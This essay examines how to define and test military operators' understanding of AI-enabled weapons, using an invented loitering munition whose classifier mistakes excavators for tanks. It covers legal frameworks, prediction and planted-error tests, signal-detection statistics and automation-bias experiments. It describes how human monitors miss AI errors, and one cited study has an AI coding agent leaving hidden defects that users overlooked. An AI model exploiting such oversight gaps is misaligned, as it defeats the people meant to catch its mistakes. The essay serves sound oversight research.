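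Horowitz and Scharre do not expect each person to have all the relevant knowledge. The tracing condition, from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's work on meaningful human control, limits how widely that knowledge can be divided. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) summarises this as "a proper moral and technical understanding" by at least one relevant person.

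Suppose an engineer knows that the munition attacks excavators but regards its use as the army's responsibility. A captain accepts responsibility for every strike but believes the munition can tell a tank from an excavator. Nobody meets the tracing condition, although together they know everything it requires.

As a test of operators, however, the condition is weaker than it looks, because the one person who understands could be a designer. If the engineer accepted the blame, the condition would hold even when the operator who launched the munition had never heard about the excavators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do want commanders to have a sound understanding of a weapon's functions and limits, but their wording doesn't guarantee it. A captain who owns the manual and has never opened it would also meet the condition, since that captain is "in the position to understand". This doesn't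 protect the person in the excavator, but it makes sense if the aim is to assign blame. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink while they could still foresee the danger.

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) instead collected what states, organisations and scholars had said about human control between 2013 and 2021, and reduced their demands to five elements: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and setting it up for the task), context control (limiting the circumstances in which it operates), predictability and accountability. The order matters because the later elements depend on the earlier ones. A commander who is aware of the weapon and its surroundings can choose sensible settings and limits. Awareness and limits make prediction possible, and all four earlier elements make it possible to hold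 someone to account.

A mistake at the start therefore affects everything after it. Kwik describes three ways awareness can fail, and any of them could affect the munition's operator. The operator may not know about the excavators. They may know the trial results but trust the screen more than those results justify, which is automation bias. Or they may know the munition well but not know that a drainage crew arrived at dawn.

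Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it, so the framework records what people have asked for and is not evidence that what they asked for works. A published peer review of Kwik's article treats predictability and accountability as goals of control rather than parts of it. If that is right, prediction is a particularly good skill to test, because an operator who predicts badly has probably made a mistake in one of the earlier steps.

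### Predicting behaviour and naming failures

Most proposals require some form of prediction. A list by Bérénice Boutin and Taylor Woodcock begins with an understanding of how a system operates and interacts with its environment, and also includes the ability to monitor the system's reliability. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) applies this list to army command.

Suppose the square of farmland contains ten armoured vehicles and fifty lorries, and the munition is equally likely to come across any of them first. If it met them all, it would attack about nine of the armoured vehicles and one of the lorries, so an operator who passes will say that roughly nine strikes in ten would hit armour. If ten excavators are also at work, it would attack about three of them, and the correct answer falls to about seven in ten. An operator who only remembers the 90% figure from the trials will give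 it both times and fail.

The second operator is right about the first field, but only by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains why this shouldn't count. Devitt applies the traditional definition of knowledge, a belief that is both true and justified, to a combatant deciding whether someone is a civilian. If the combatant decides that a person is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them, the belief may be true. But the organisation also treats fighters, so the belief isn't justified, and the combatant could easily be wrong about the next patient.

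Adequate understanding also includes being able to name the conditions in which a weapon may fail. For the munition, a good answer would be that it often attacks excavators and that nobody knows what it does in fog. Saying that no system is perfect would be too vague. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini want training to cover both established and likely limits. The likely ones are harder to teach. Trials have established that the munition attacks excavators, but a problem in fog is only a reasonable suspicion.

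In *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2023 paper with the same title as the 2026 one, Devitt gives a longer list of requirements for commanders of autonomous systems. They should know a system's reasoning, its manoeuvres and the conditions under which it halts, and be able to reason with probabilities. Devitt suggests that states could test commanders on such abilities and on particular scenarios, but leaves each state to decide how much training is enough.

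An operator can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other. One might recite every known fault and still be unable to say how ten excavators would change the odds. Another might correctly forecast the average result of a hundred launches without knowing which launches will go wrong.

### Accepting or rejecting an output

The next condition applies once the system has produced an output to judge. Suppose the army also uses the munition's classifier for decision support. The classifier marks a vehicle on an analyst's screen as armoured, with a score of 0.95, and the analyst decides whether to propose the vehicle as a target.

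According to Horowitz and Scharre, the original 2013 definition of meaningful human control by the group Article 36 required information on why the system had suggested a particular object. A less demanding version requires only that the analyst can justify accepting or rejecting the suggestion with something other than the suggestion itself. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI in general, says people should be ready to step in when evidence emerges that a system is mistaken or is operating outside its domain.

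An analyst rejects a confidence score of 0.95 because the picture shows a digger's arm, which is evidence that the system is wrong about this vehicle. An hour later, the same analyst rejects another 0.95 because fog has come in, although nothing in the picture looks wrong. Both decisions pass, and so does accepting a mark because intercepted radio traffic puts an armoured company on that road, but accepting one "because it's 95% sure" fails.

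In a similar example from Devitt's 2023 paper, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but the object is actually cardboard wheels set up as a decoy. Devitt asks whether people can feasibly know when a reading is untrustworthy, and notes that some researchers compare getting a machine to recognise this itself to a problem that may have no computable solution. This is another reason for analysts to look for evidence besides the confidence score.

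For the munition's operator, this condition applies only during the dive. Before launch, there is no output to accept or reject.

### Saying what a different picture would have done

A person can have a true belief and good reasons for it and still be right by accident. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building. A data feed that has always been reliable shows civilians walking past, so the soldier holds fire. But the enemy has taken over the feed, and the civilians it shows are fake. By coincidence, there are real civilians in front of the building. The soldier's belief is true and justified, but the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

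Devitt answers such cases with the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that knowledge has to track the facts. Someone knows that there are civilians in the street only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to machines, so a classifier that relies on the wrong feature fails the condition even when its answers are right.

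The matching condition for an operator is being able to say how a change in the input would change the output. Suppose most of the armoured vehicles in the munition's training pictures were raising dust, and the classifier learned to give dust a lot of weight. An operator meets the condition if they can say that a tank parked on wet ground would get a lower score than one raising dust, and that a combine harvester on dry stubble would get too high a score. An operator who expects a tank to get the same score anywhere does not meet it.

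Nozick's condition is too strict if taken literally, because every classifier makes some mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. The same must apply to operators. An operator who correctly predicted the effects of dust, snow and camouflage nets should not fail for getting low sun wrong.

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a related condition for commanders, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if it would follow from their order in all relevantly similar situations, and would not happen without the order. To know they have this control, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this confidence has to fall as the battlefield gets more crowded and less orderly.

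### Knowing when to stop the system

The munition's dive takes twelve seconds, and the abort signal stops working four seconds before impact, so the operator has eight seconds to look, decide and press the button. An operator who knows only where the button is does not pass. To pass, an operator also needs to know this time limit and to have decided beforehand what would make them call off the dive, such as a digger's arm or people standing nearby. They also need to know that the link drops out behind the ridge to the north.

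The 2026 paper *Meaningful Human Command* requires that operators have enough time to understand the information and make a decision, because the ability to intervene means little without it. ICRAC's 2014 proposal went further and required a means of rapidly suspending or aborting every attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that this would outlaw even the sling and stone, since only some modern weapons allow an attack to be aborted after launch.

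If there is no link, the operator has to decide in advance when the system should stop. In a 2023 paper, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak. A commander would work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, then sign a directive setting out what the system may and may not do while nobody can reach it. Devitt admits that much of the evidence suggests the medical documents do little to improve the outcomes that matter.

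An operator who relies on a stopping rule also has to know whether the munition can detect the condition that is supposed to stop it. The munition can abort after forty minutes because it has a clock, but it can abort when a bus comes near only if somebody has trained it to recognise buses.

### When two conditions disagree

One operator has flown the munition two hundred times in training, always over dry ground in early June. They predict its results very well but have never thought about dust. An officer who used to work for the manufacturer knows how dust affects the munition but has never seen the trial figures. The operator passes on prediction and fails on changed inputs, and the officer does the reverse.

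The first operator is the better person to put in charge on a June morning with no farm machinery about. Their forecast that nine strikes in ten will hit armour is about right, while the second operator could not say whether it will be nine or five. When the harvest begins in August, the first operator still forecasts nine in ten. But combines are now raising dust all over the valley and the munition starts to attack them, which the second operator would have predicted.

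The prediction test covers conditions the operator has met, and the changed-input test gives some idea of how long their predictions will stay accurate. It would be unreasonable to ground the first operator in June for failing the changed-input test. But someone who can pass it has to decide when that operator's experience stops being a guide, and tell the operator before the harvest.

### Whether any condition is necessary or sufficient

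What counts as adequate understanding depends on whether the system attacks by itself or makes recommendations. The table gives a judgement for each condition, based on the legal duties and the examples above.

| Condition | Launching the munition | Using the classifier as decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour | Necessary, because the operator has no other basis for expecting lawful effects | Not necessary if the analyst can verify each target by other means |
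| Name failure conditions | Necessary, because the limits on area and time depend on them | Useful for deciding which targets need a closer look |
| Justify accepting or rejecting an output | Impossible before launch, necessary during a dive that the operator can stop | Necessary |
| Say how a changed input would change the output | Necessary for someone in the chain, but not always for the operator | Useful, but independent evidence can replace it |
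| Know when to stop | Necessary, though limits set before launch must do the work if there is no link | Necessary, because new facts can make an approved target unlawful |

An analyst who checks every proposed target against good independent evidence could act lawfully without any idea of the software's error rate, though they would waste a lot of time if the software were bad. This makes prediction the surprising row, because it seems to be the most basic kind of understanding.

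Even all five conditions together are not sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway. They regard the weapon as under meaningful human control and the commander as clearly guilty. An operator can also know everything on the list and fail to act on it.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes adding the conditions up into a weighted score for the state that deploys a cyber weapon, rather than asking which are necessary. Understanding the system and predicting its actions each count for 25%, the ability to override it for 30%, and time to intervene and the ability to audit decisions for 10% each. The paper calls the weights illustrative and reports finding no published study in which people were asked to weigh this set of factors.

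A score like this is flawed because a strength can make up for any weakness. If the scores are simply added, a state that did not understand its weapon at all but had full marks for everything else would get 75%. For the munition, someone could have an excellent abort button but not know how the classifier responds to an excavator. Requiring a minimum mark for each necessary condition would avoid this.

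### Whether the standard should rise with the risk to civilians

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, hold that control comes in degrees and varies with the setting and with the people and machines available. Horowitz and Scharre's second condition already varies with the setting, because "enough to ensure that the action is lawful" is far more beside a town than in an empty desert.

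A rough calculation shows how steeply the evidence an operator needs can rise with the number of civilians at risk. Suppose one strike in ten hits the wrong vehicle. If that vehicle is a lorry on an empty road and only its driver would die, the expected toll is 0.1 civilian deaths per strike. If the wrong vehicle is beside a market and the blast would kill twenty people, no more than one strike in 200 can go wrong if the toll is to stay at 0.1. The operator at the market therefore needs far more evidence to be confident that the error rate is low enough.

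A sliding scale depends on someone correctly judging which areas are low-risk. A commander who wrongly thinks the farmland is empty will apply the lowest standard where it does the most damage. So every operator, wherever they are, should have to know the munition's main failures and how to stop it. Other requirements, such as the precision of the forecast and the range of changed inputs the operator can handle, could rise with the number of civilians nearby.

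Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer one way to write this down. Engineers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate, and these researchers would add the situations in which a system ought or ought not to operate. The manual should forbid using the munition over a village street on market day, even if it can work there and regardless of what the operator knows.

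Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and would require more human control as the risk rises. Their five levels of control range from a person selecting and attacking each target to a program doing both, based on goals set before launch. By default, a person would have to choose each target, though a program could suggest some. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. For example, in a desert or on the high seas, with no civilians present, a program might select targets for a person to approve. Weapons that only defend against incoming missiles or other objects might need no more than a supervisor with a veto.

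The invented munition does badly under these rules because it is an offensive weapon, attacks vehicles with people in them, loiters, and uses a targeting rule learned from data. An operator who passed all five tests of understanding would still lack meaningful control in Amoroso and Tamburrini's sense, though Horowitz and Scharre might well let them launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that conditions can change while a weapon circles, so what the operator knew at launch goes out of date. They would accept a launch without later approval only if the area and time were so limited that the operator was really choosing the target, and the munition's sixteen square kilometres and forty minutes are probably too much.

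They support their caution with the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that could search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. This shows that one air force wanted closer control in one war, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge before launch can never be enough. Such knowledge may be enough for a munition sent over open sea for five minutes.

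### How far experts agree about control

All these proposals assume that experts mean roughly the same thing by control. Researchers from the Dutch research organisation TNO and two Australian institutions checked this in a study published in 2025. They interviewed twelve specialists for about two hours each: four in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one from the military.

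The interviewers described eight systems, among them a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a loitering munition that hunts radars, and a small drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. They showed each specialist three systems at a time and asked how two were alike and different from the third. A specialist might answer that a person controls the Reaper throughout its flight, but controls the other two only before launch. The specialists then rated all eight systems on every distinction they had made.

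The twelve specialists produced 156 distinctions. After the researchers merged those that seemed to mean the same thing, 17 came up at least twice, and none was used by all twelve specialists. The average overlap between two specialists' lists was about 0.18, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If two specialists each made ten distinctions, they would share about three. Autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control came up most often. When several specialists used the same idea, they disagreed most about how to apply trust, training, moral sensitivity and team membership.

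Part of this comes from the method, which encourages people to find new contrasts in their own words. The researchers knew of no comparable figure from another field, so it is unclear whether 0.18 is unusually low. The study also had only one military participant, so it is weak evidence of what officers think.

The disagreements about particular weapons are more informative. Some specialists saw no fundamental difference between the radar-hunting munition and the drone that uses face recognition to select the people it kills. Others thought that unreliable face recognition made the drone highly immoral. Several said they could not judge a system properly without knowing how its makers had tested the algorithm and exactly where people would use it. The munition's operator needs much the same information.

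## How an operator's understanding can be measured

Asking operators whether they understand a system is the easiest test, but it is unreliable because people can be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes did the work correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. The researchers compared the participants' own reports with their results, logged actions, gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of a defect. Programming is very different from targeting, but these findings are a good reason not to rely on questionnaires. An army needs tasks that someone who misunderstands the system will get wrong. The invented loitering munition and its classifier show how the main tasks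 work.

### Predicting what the system will do

Testers run the classifier on pictures the operator has never seen and hide the results. For each picture, the operator predicts whether the classifier marked the vehicle as armoured. An answer is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when the classifier was wrong. For example, if the classifier marked an excavator as armoured, the correct answer is "armoured".

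An operator can easily pass this test without understanding the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the 100 pictures show 40 armoured vehicles, 40 lorries and 20 excavators, and the classifier performs as it did in the munition's trials. It will mark about 36 of the armoured vehicles, one lorry and six excavators. An operator who believes the classifier never makes a mistake will predict its output correctly about 89 times out of 100.

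Testers can avoid this by using matched pairs. One picture shows a tank raising dust and the other shows the same tank on wet ground, and the operator scores only by predicting the classifier's answer to both correctly. Someone who ignores dust will give the same prediction twice and fail whenever the classifier's answers differ. Pairs also test whether the operator can predict how a change in the input would change the output. For a whole launch, testers can ask the operator how many of the next ten strikes will hit armour, then add ten excavators to the map and ask again.

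An operator can do well on a prediction test through experience, without understanding the weapon. One who had flown the munition only in June would do very well on pictures taken in June, and the test would reveal the gap in understanding only if it included unfamiliar scenes, such as a combine harvester in August. Even so, prediction is the most useful test for a weapon with no radio link.

### Spotting planted errors

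For a decision-support system, testers mix wrong recommendations with right ones and record which the operator rejects. The best errors to plant are those the system's classifier made in trials. If testers invent their own, such as a bus labelled as a tank, operators may learn to recognise the testers' style.

An analyst who knows what an excavator looks like can reject the classifier's mark on one while knowing nothing about the classifier. That is enough to stop a strike on that excavator, but it is not evidence that the analyst would know to be careful in fog, when nothing in the picture looks wrong. Asking for a reason after each decision helps testers distinguish recognizing the object from understanding the classifier, as long as they decide beforehand which reasons count as understanding.

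It also helps to test people with and without the system. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used five studies in which the same people judged the same cases alone and with AI advice. Suppose an analyst recognises 18 of 20 excavators alone, but only 12 of 20 when the classifier has already marked them as armoured. The analyst can usually tell an excavator from a tank, and the classifier's label is causing the six extra mistakes.

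### Freezing a simulation

The engineer Mica Endsley developed a test in the 1980s for people who have to follow a changing situation, such as pilots. While the operator works in a simulator, the testers stop the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and ask what is going on. They then check the answers against the simulator's records.

The questions follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, describes these as perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The munition's operator might have to say where the vehicles are, which of them the classifier is likely to mistake for armour, and what the munition will do in the next thirty seconds if nobody intervenes. Asking the crew of the *Vincennes* in a rehearsal whether the airliner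 was climbing or descending might have exposed their mistake.

Someone with a good memory for screens can answer the first question without understanding the munition, so the other two should count for more. Operators who have been through many freezes also start rehearsing the likely answers, which improves their scores but distracts them from the job, so testers have to keep changing the questions. Only the first freeze in a long session fairly measures how far an operator's attention had drifted, because a freeze wakes up a drowsy operator.

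### Stopping the system in time

The munition's operator has eight seconds to call off a dive. Testers stage dives in a simulator, some at lawful targets and some that the operator should stop, and record when the operator aborts. They include lawful targets because an operator could otherwise pass by aborting every time.

Testers need to count late aborts and find out why they were late, because an average reaction time doesn't show how often an operator misses the deadline. If an operator takes six seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds and normally distributed times, about 16% of their aborts will miss an eight-second deadline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which depends on noticing the relevant cues, from intervention, which depends on having the opportunity, ability and resources to act. An eye tracker can help testers tell which of the two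 failed. An operator who never looked at the digger's arm missed the cue, while one who looked at it after two seconds and pressed the button after nine saw the cue but didn't know what to do or couldn't decide.

Pressing a button quickly shows very little understanding. Puscas notes that the Patriot crews in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with displays that were confusing and sometimes wrong. That was plenty of time to press a button, but the crews also had to realise that the computer was wrong. A better exercise for the munition's operator would send the munition towards the ridge that blocks the radio link. An operator who understands the system will act before the munition goes behind the ridge, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

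When an operator fails to stop a system, the fault is sometimes in the system's design. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hazard analysis of a drone flown by a neural network. Before the flight tests, experts found that some procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous. An operator might have failed to stop that drone despite understanding it as well as anyone could.

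### Why overall accuracy misleads

Measuring only accuracy can rank an operator who catches no errors above one who catches most of them. Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. An operator who accepts them all makes the correct decision 95% of the time but catches no errors. A second operator rejects 90% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones. This operator catches 45 of the 50 errors but also rejects 190 correct recommendations, and so makes the correct decision only 80.5% of the time.

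Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. Here, a hit means rejecting a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the operator. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but the amount varies from case to case, so the two sets form overlapping bell curves. The operator rejects any recommendation that arouses more suspicion than a threshold called the criterion.

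Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, 90% of it lies below 1.28 and 20% lies below −0.84. The second operator's sensitivity is therefore 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. Someone who rejects recommendations at random has a sensitivity of 0.

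| Operator | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 95% | Cannot be calculated |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The second operator | 90% | 20% | 80.5% | 2.1 |
| Equally able, but more trusting | 68% | 5% | 94% | 2.1 |
| Equally able, but more suspicious | 99% | 58% | 45% | 2.1 |

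The last three operators can tell right from wrong recommendations equally well, yet their accuracy ranges from 45% to 94%. A sensitivity (d′) of 2.1 is also hard to achieve. When people in the studies used by Berger and colleagues initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4.

Training can raise sensitivity, but someone still has to decide where the threshold should be. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the person and the classifier as two detectors working together, and relates the best threshold to the payoffs of each outcome. A wrong recommendation is 0.63 times as likely as a right one to arouse a level of suspicion exactly at the second operator's threshold. Because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one,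 about 30 right ones arouse that level of suspicion for each wrong one. Rejecting all the recommendations at that level makes sense only if approving a wrong target is at least 30 times as bad as losing a right one. If the wrong target is a full bus, most people would accept a far higher ratio. Testers can measure an operator's threshold, but whoever answers for the strikes should choose the ratio.

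Rewarding hits alone would push the threshold too far the other way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose makers earn more if it catches a higher share of attacks. They could build one that raises too many false alarms to be usable. An operator whose promotion depends on catching planted errors has the same incentive to accept false alarms.

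Sensitivity has no finite value for an operator who catches every error, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which the hazard-recognition study used, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, an operator who catches every planted error and rejects 20% of the right recommendations has a d′ of 2.8 if the test contains 20 errors and 3.2 if it contains 50. The operator who accepted all 1,000 recommendations gets a d′ of about 0.95, only because the test contained more right recommendations than wrong ones. Any pass mark therefore needs a fixed number of trials and a rule for operators who never reject anything.

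Like a classifier's average accuracy, a single d′ can hide a particular weakness. If the five errors that the second operator missed were the only five that involved fog, the operator caught no errors in fog, and the d′ of 2.1 does not show this.

### How many planted errors are enough

Ten planted errors are too few to show with 95% confidence that an operator catches more than three in four. An operator who catches three in four on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

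To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches more than 90% of errors, testers need to plant 29 errors, and the operator must catch them all. An operator who catches exactly 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 in a row. Since that is below 5%, testers can reasonably conclude from a perfect score that the true rate is higher. With 28 errors the chance is 5.2%, which is just too high. Showing that the operator catches more than 99% takes 299 errors, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%. If testers allow one miss, they need 46 errors for the 90% threshold and 473 for the 99% threshold.

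The shorter test fails many good operators. An operator who catches 95% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. To have an 80% chance of passing, an operator would need to catch more than 99%. An army that needs a lot of operators will be tempted to let people retake the test until they pass. That would undermine the test, because a person who catches exactly 90% of errors has about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

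Time is another difficulty. If the system is wrong once in twenty recommendations, a test needs 580 recommendations to include 29 errors. At a minute each, that takes nearly ten hours. Including 299 errors would take about 100 hours. Testers can shorten the test by making half the recommendations wrong, but operators will soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine pictures of yellow excavators are closer to one trial than to 29, because an operator who has learned to look for the excavator's arm will catch them all. An army also cannot certify 29 operators by testing each on one error. If all 29 caught their errors, that would be good evidence about the group's average, but the group could still include someone who catches only half of such errors.

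Each condition that matters needs its own set of errors, so testing for excavators, fog, dusk and decoys would take at least 116 errors. Skipping conditions to save time is risky, because a good result in one setting may not carry over to a similar one. Researchers at the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2025) simulated several ways of combining people and AI in an area with improvised bombs. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of bombs greatly changed how well some of these arrangements did relative to others.

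Most armies can probably test each operator on at most 29 errors for each of a few serious dangers. This is worth doing, but an operator could still miss nearly one error in ten.

### What the Pentagon and UNIDIR ask for

The February 2025 guidebook is the closest thing to an official list of such tests. Following a framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, it recommends checking how well users' mental models let them predict the system's behavior, and whether they know its limits. It also recommends measuring situation awareness with something better than self-report, but advises against committing to this without adequate resources. Testers should also compare users' trust in the system with its performance across operating conditions. The guidebook adds that they should assess training on representative soldiers, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked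 "golden" crews.

The Department of Defense also considers test outcomes insufficient by themselves, because testers can infer little about untested conditions from a good decision in one test. They have to find out whether the decision was made for valid reasons. The same problem arises when an operator forecasts correctly by luck.

The guidebook's list sets no pass marks or number of trials, so two test teams could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same operator. It refers to existing measures of trust, automation bias, stress and workload. But measures of how well a person and a machine work together are still evolving, and the office that produced the framework knew of no ready-made way to measure the effect of a system's explanations.

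Under the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, testers would check whether people who supervise a system respond effectively to its alerts. This check does not cover the dangerous case in which the system is wrong and gives no alert. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, which leaves out an analyst who approves targets on a screen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. But the "response time" and "workload" among its listed measures refer to how quickly the system responds and how much work the system can handle. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

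In UNIDIR's study, Puscas says operators need a good mental model of a weapon before they use it, including how far its autonomous functions extend, how its behaviour changes between environments and where it is most vulnerable. Training also has to break old habits, since people tend to treat a new interface like the last one they used. Puscas proposes no test of whether the training has worked.

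In the study, Puscas imagines a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks what the remaining 13% means and whether the screen should show certainty or uncertainty. Testers could easily turn this example into a test by showing operators the same cases on different days, once as "87% certain" and once as "13% uncertain". An operator who approves a case with the first wording and rejects it with the second has not understood the number.

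### Tired operators and test days

Most tests take place in the morning, with rested people who have just finished a course. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect constant vigilance from someone who supervises a machine, and notes that error rates rise the longer people do repetitive or supervisory work. Testers should therefore also plant errors late in a shift. If an operator catches 28 of 30 errors in the first hour and 18 of 30 in the sixth, the average of 77% obscures the drop, and the sensible response is to shorten the shift.

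Tests should also vary time pressure. Testers can give an operator thirty seconds for each recommendation, then fifteen, then five, and see when sensitivity starts to fall. If it falls sharply when the operator has less than fifteen seconds, the army has a good reason to make fifteen seconds the minimum, or to accept that at higher speeds the operator is not much of a safeguard.

Stress is harder to reproduce. Testers can add noise, lost sleep and sudden bursts of work, but people in a simulator know their lives are not at risk. The Department of Defense admits that its methods for testing human-machine teams rely on people responding predictably, which they may not do under stress. Puscas mentions air-traffic-control simulations in which researchers used eye movements to track mental workload. Such physiological measures help only a little, because a targeting operator who shows no sign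 of strain might have the situation fully under control or might not have noticed that anything is wrong.

Skills also fade, and a reliable system makes this worse because it gives operators little practice at dealing with failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. An end-of-course certificate is therefore weak evidence of skill a year later. An army could retest some operators after three months and others after six, with no refresher in between, and use the results to decide how often everyone needs training. For skills that operators need when the system fails, the retest should include a period with the system switched off.

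The hardest problem to fix is that people on a test know that some of the recommendations are wrong. This need not change their sensitivity, but it lowers their threshold for rejecting a recommendation. The second operator rejected 20% of right recommendations on test day and caught 90% of the errors. If the same person rejects only 2% of right recommendations in ordinary work and their d′ stays at 2.1, they will catch about 53% of the errors. Testers can look for this shift by comparing rejection rates for similar targets on test days and ordinary days.

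Airports avoid the problem by testing people while they work. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether the threat was real. An army could do the same during exercises, planting one or two errors a week until each operator had faced 29 over several months. The method would be dangerous in live operations, because an operator who missed a planted error would have approved a strike on something that should not be hit. The software would have to block that strike every time, and operators would have to keep treating every target as real while knowing that some were not.

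## Whether operators act on what they understand

An operator who knows that a classifier confuses excavators with tanks may still approve a strike on an excavator at the end of a long shift. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that should lead them to reject it, and algorithm aversion when they reject output they should accept. In most legal and ethical writing on targeting software, the concern is automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that scholars repeat this concern so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is justified.

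Researchers have now run a few experiments with soldiers and cadets. All of them concern decision support, so they provide little evidence about the users of autonomous weapons.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) provides a baseline from civilians. In its experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

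People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

The study is weaker evidence about knowledge than it looks, because a short quiz made up only a fifth of its measure of background. The rest was familiarity with AI and experience of using it. Of the 9,000 people, 25 answered the quiz questions correctly. The people at the top of the scale had mostly heard about AI and used it, which is very different from knowing how a particular targeting system fails.

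In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results come from the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
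|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The AI was wrong in only about half of these rounds, so the percentages understate how often its mistakes misled people. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and views of AI.

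The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% on the practice test, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but a test of five pictures is a crude measure of skill.

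The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, then 229 rejections would mean that they refused good advice 89% of the time. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

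It is also debatable whether participants should have accepted the advice. It was right half the time in a choice between two answers, which is no better than a coin toss. The best policy was to ignore it and study the picture, but participants could not have known this at the start.

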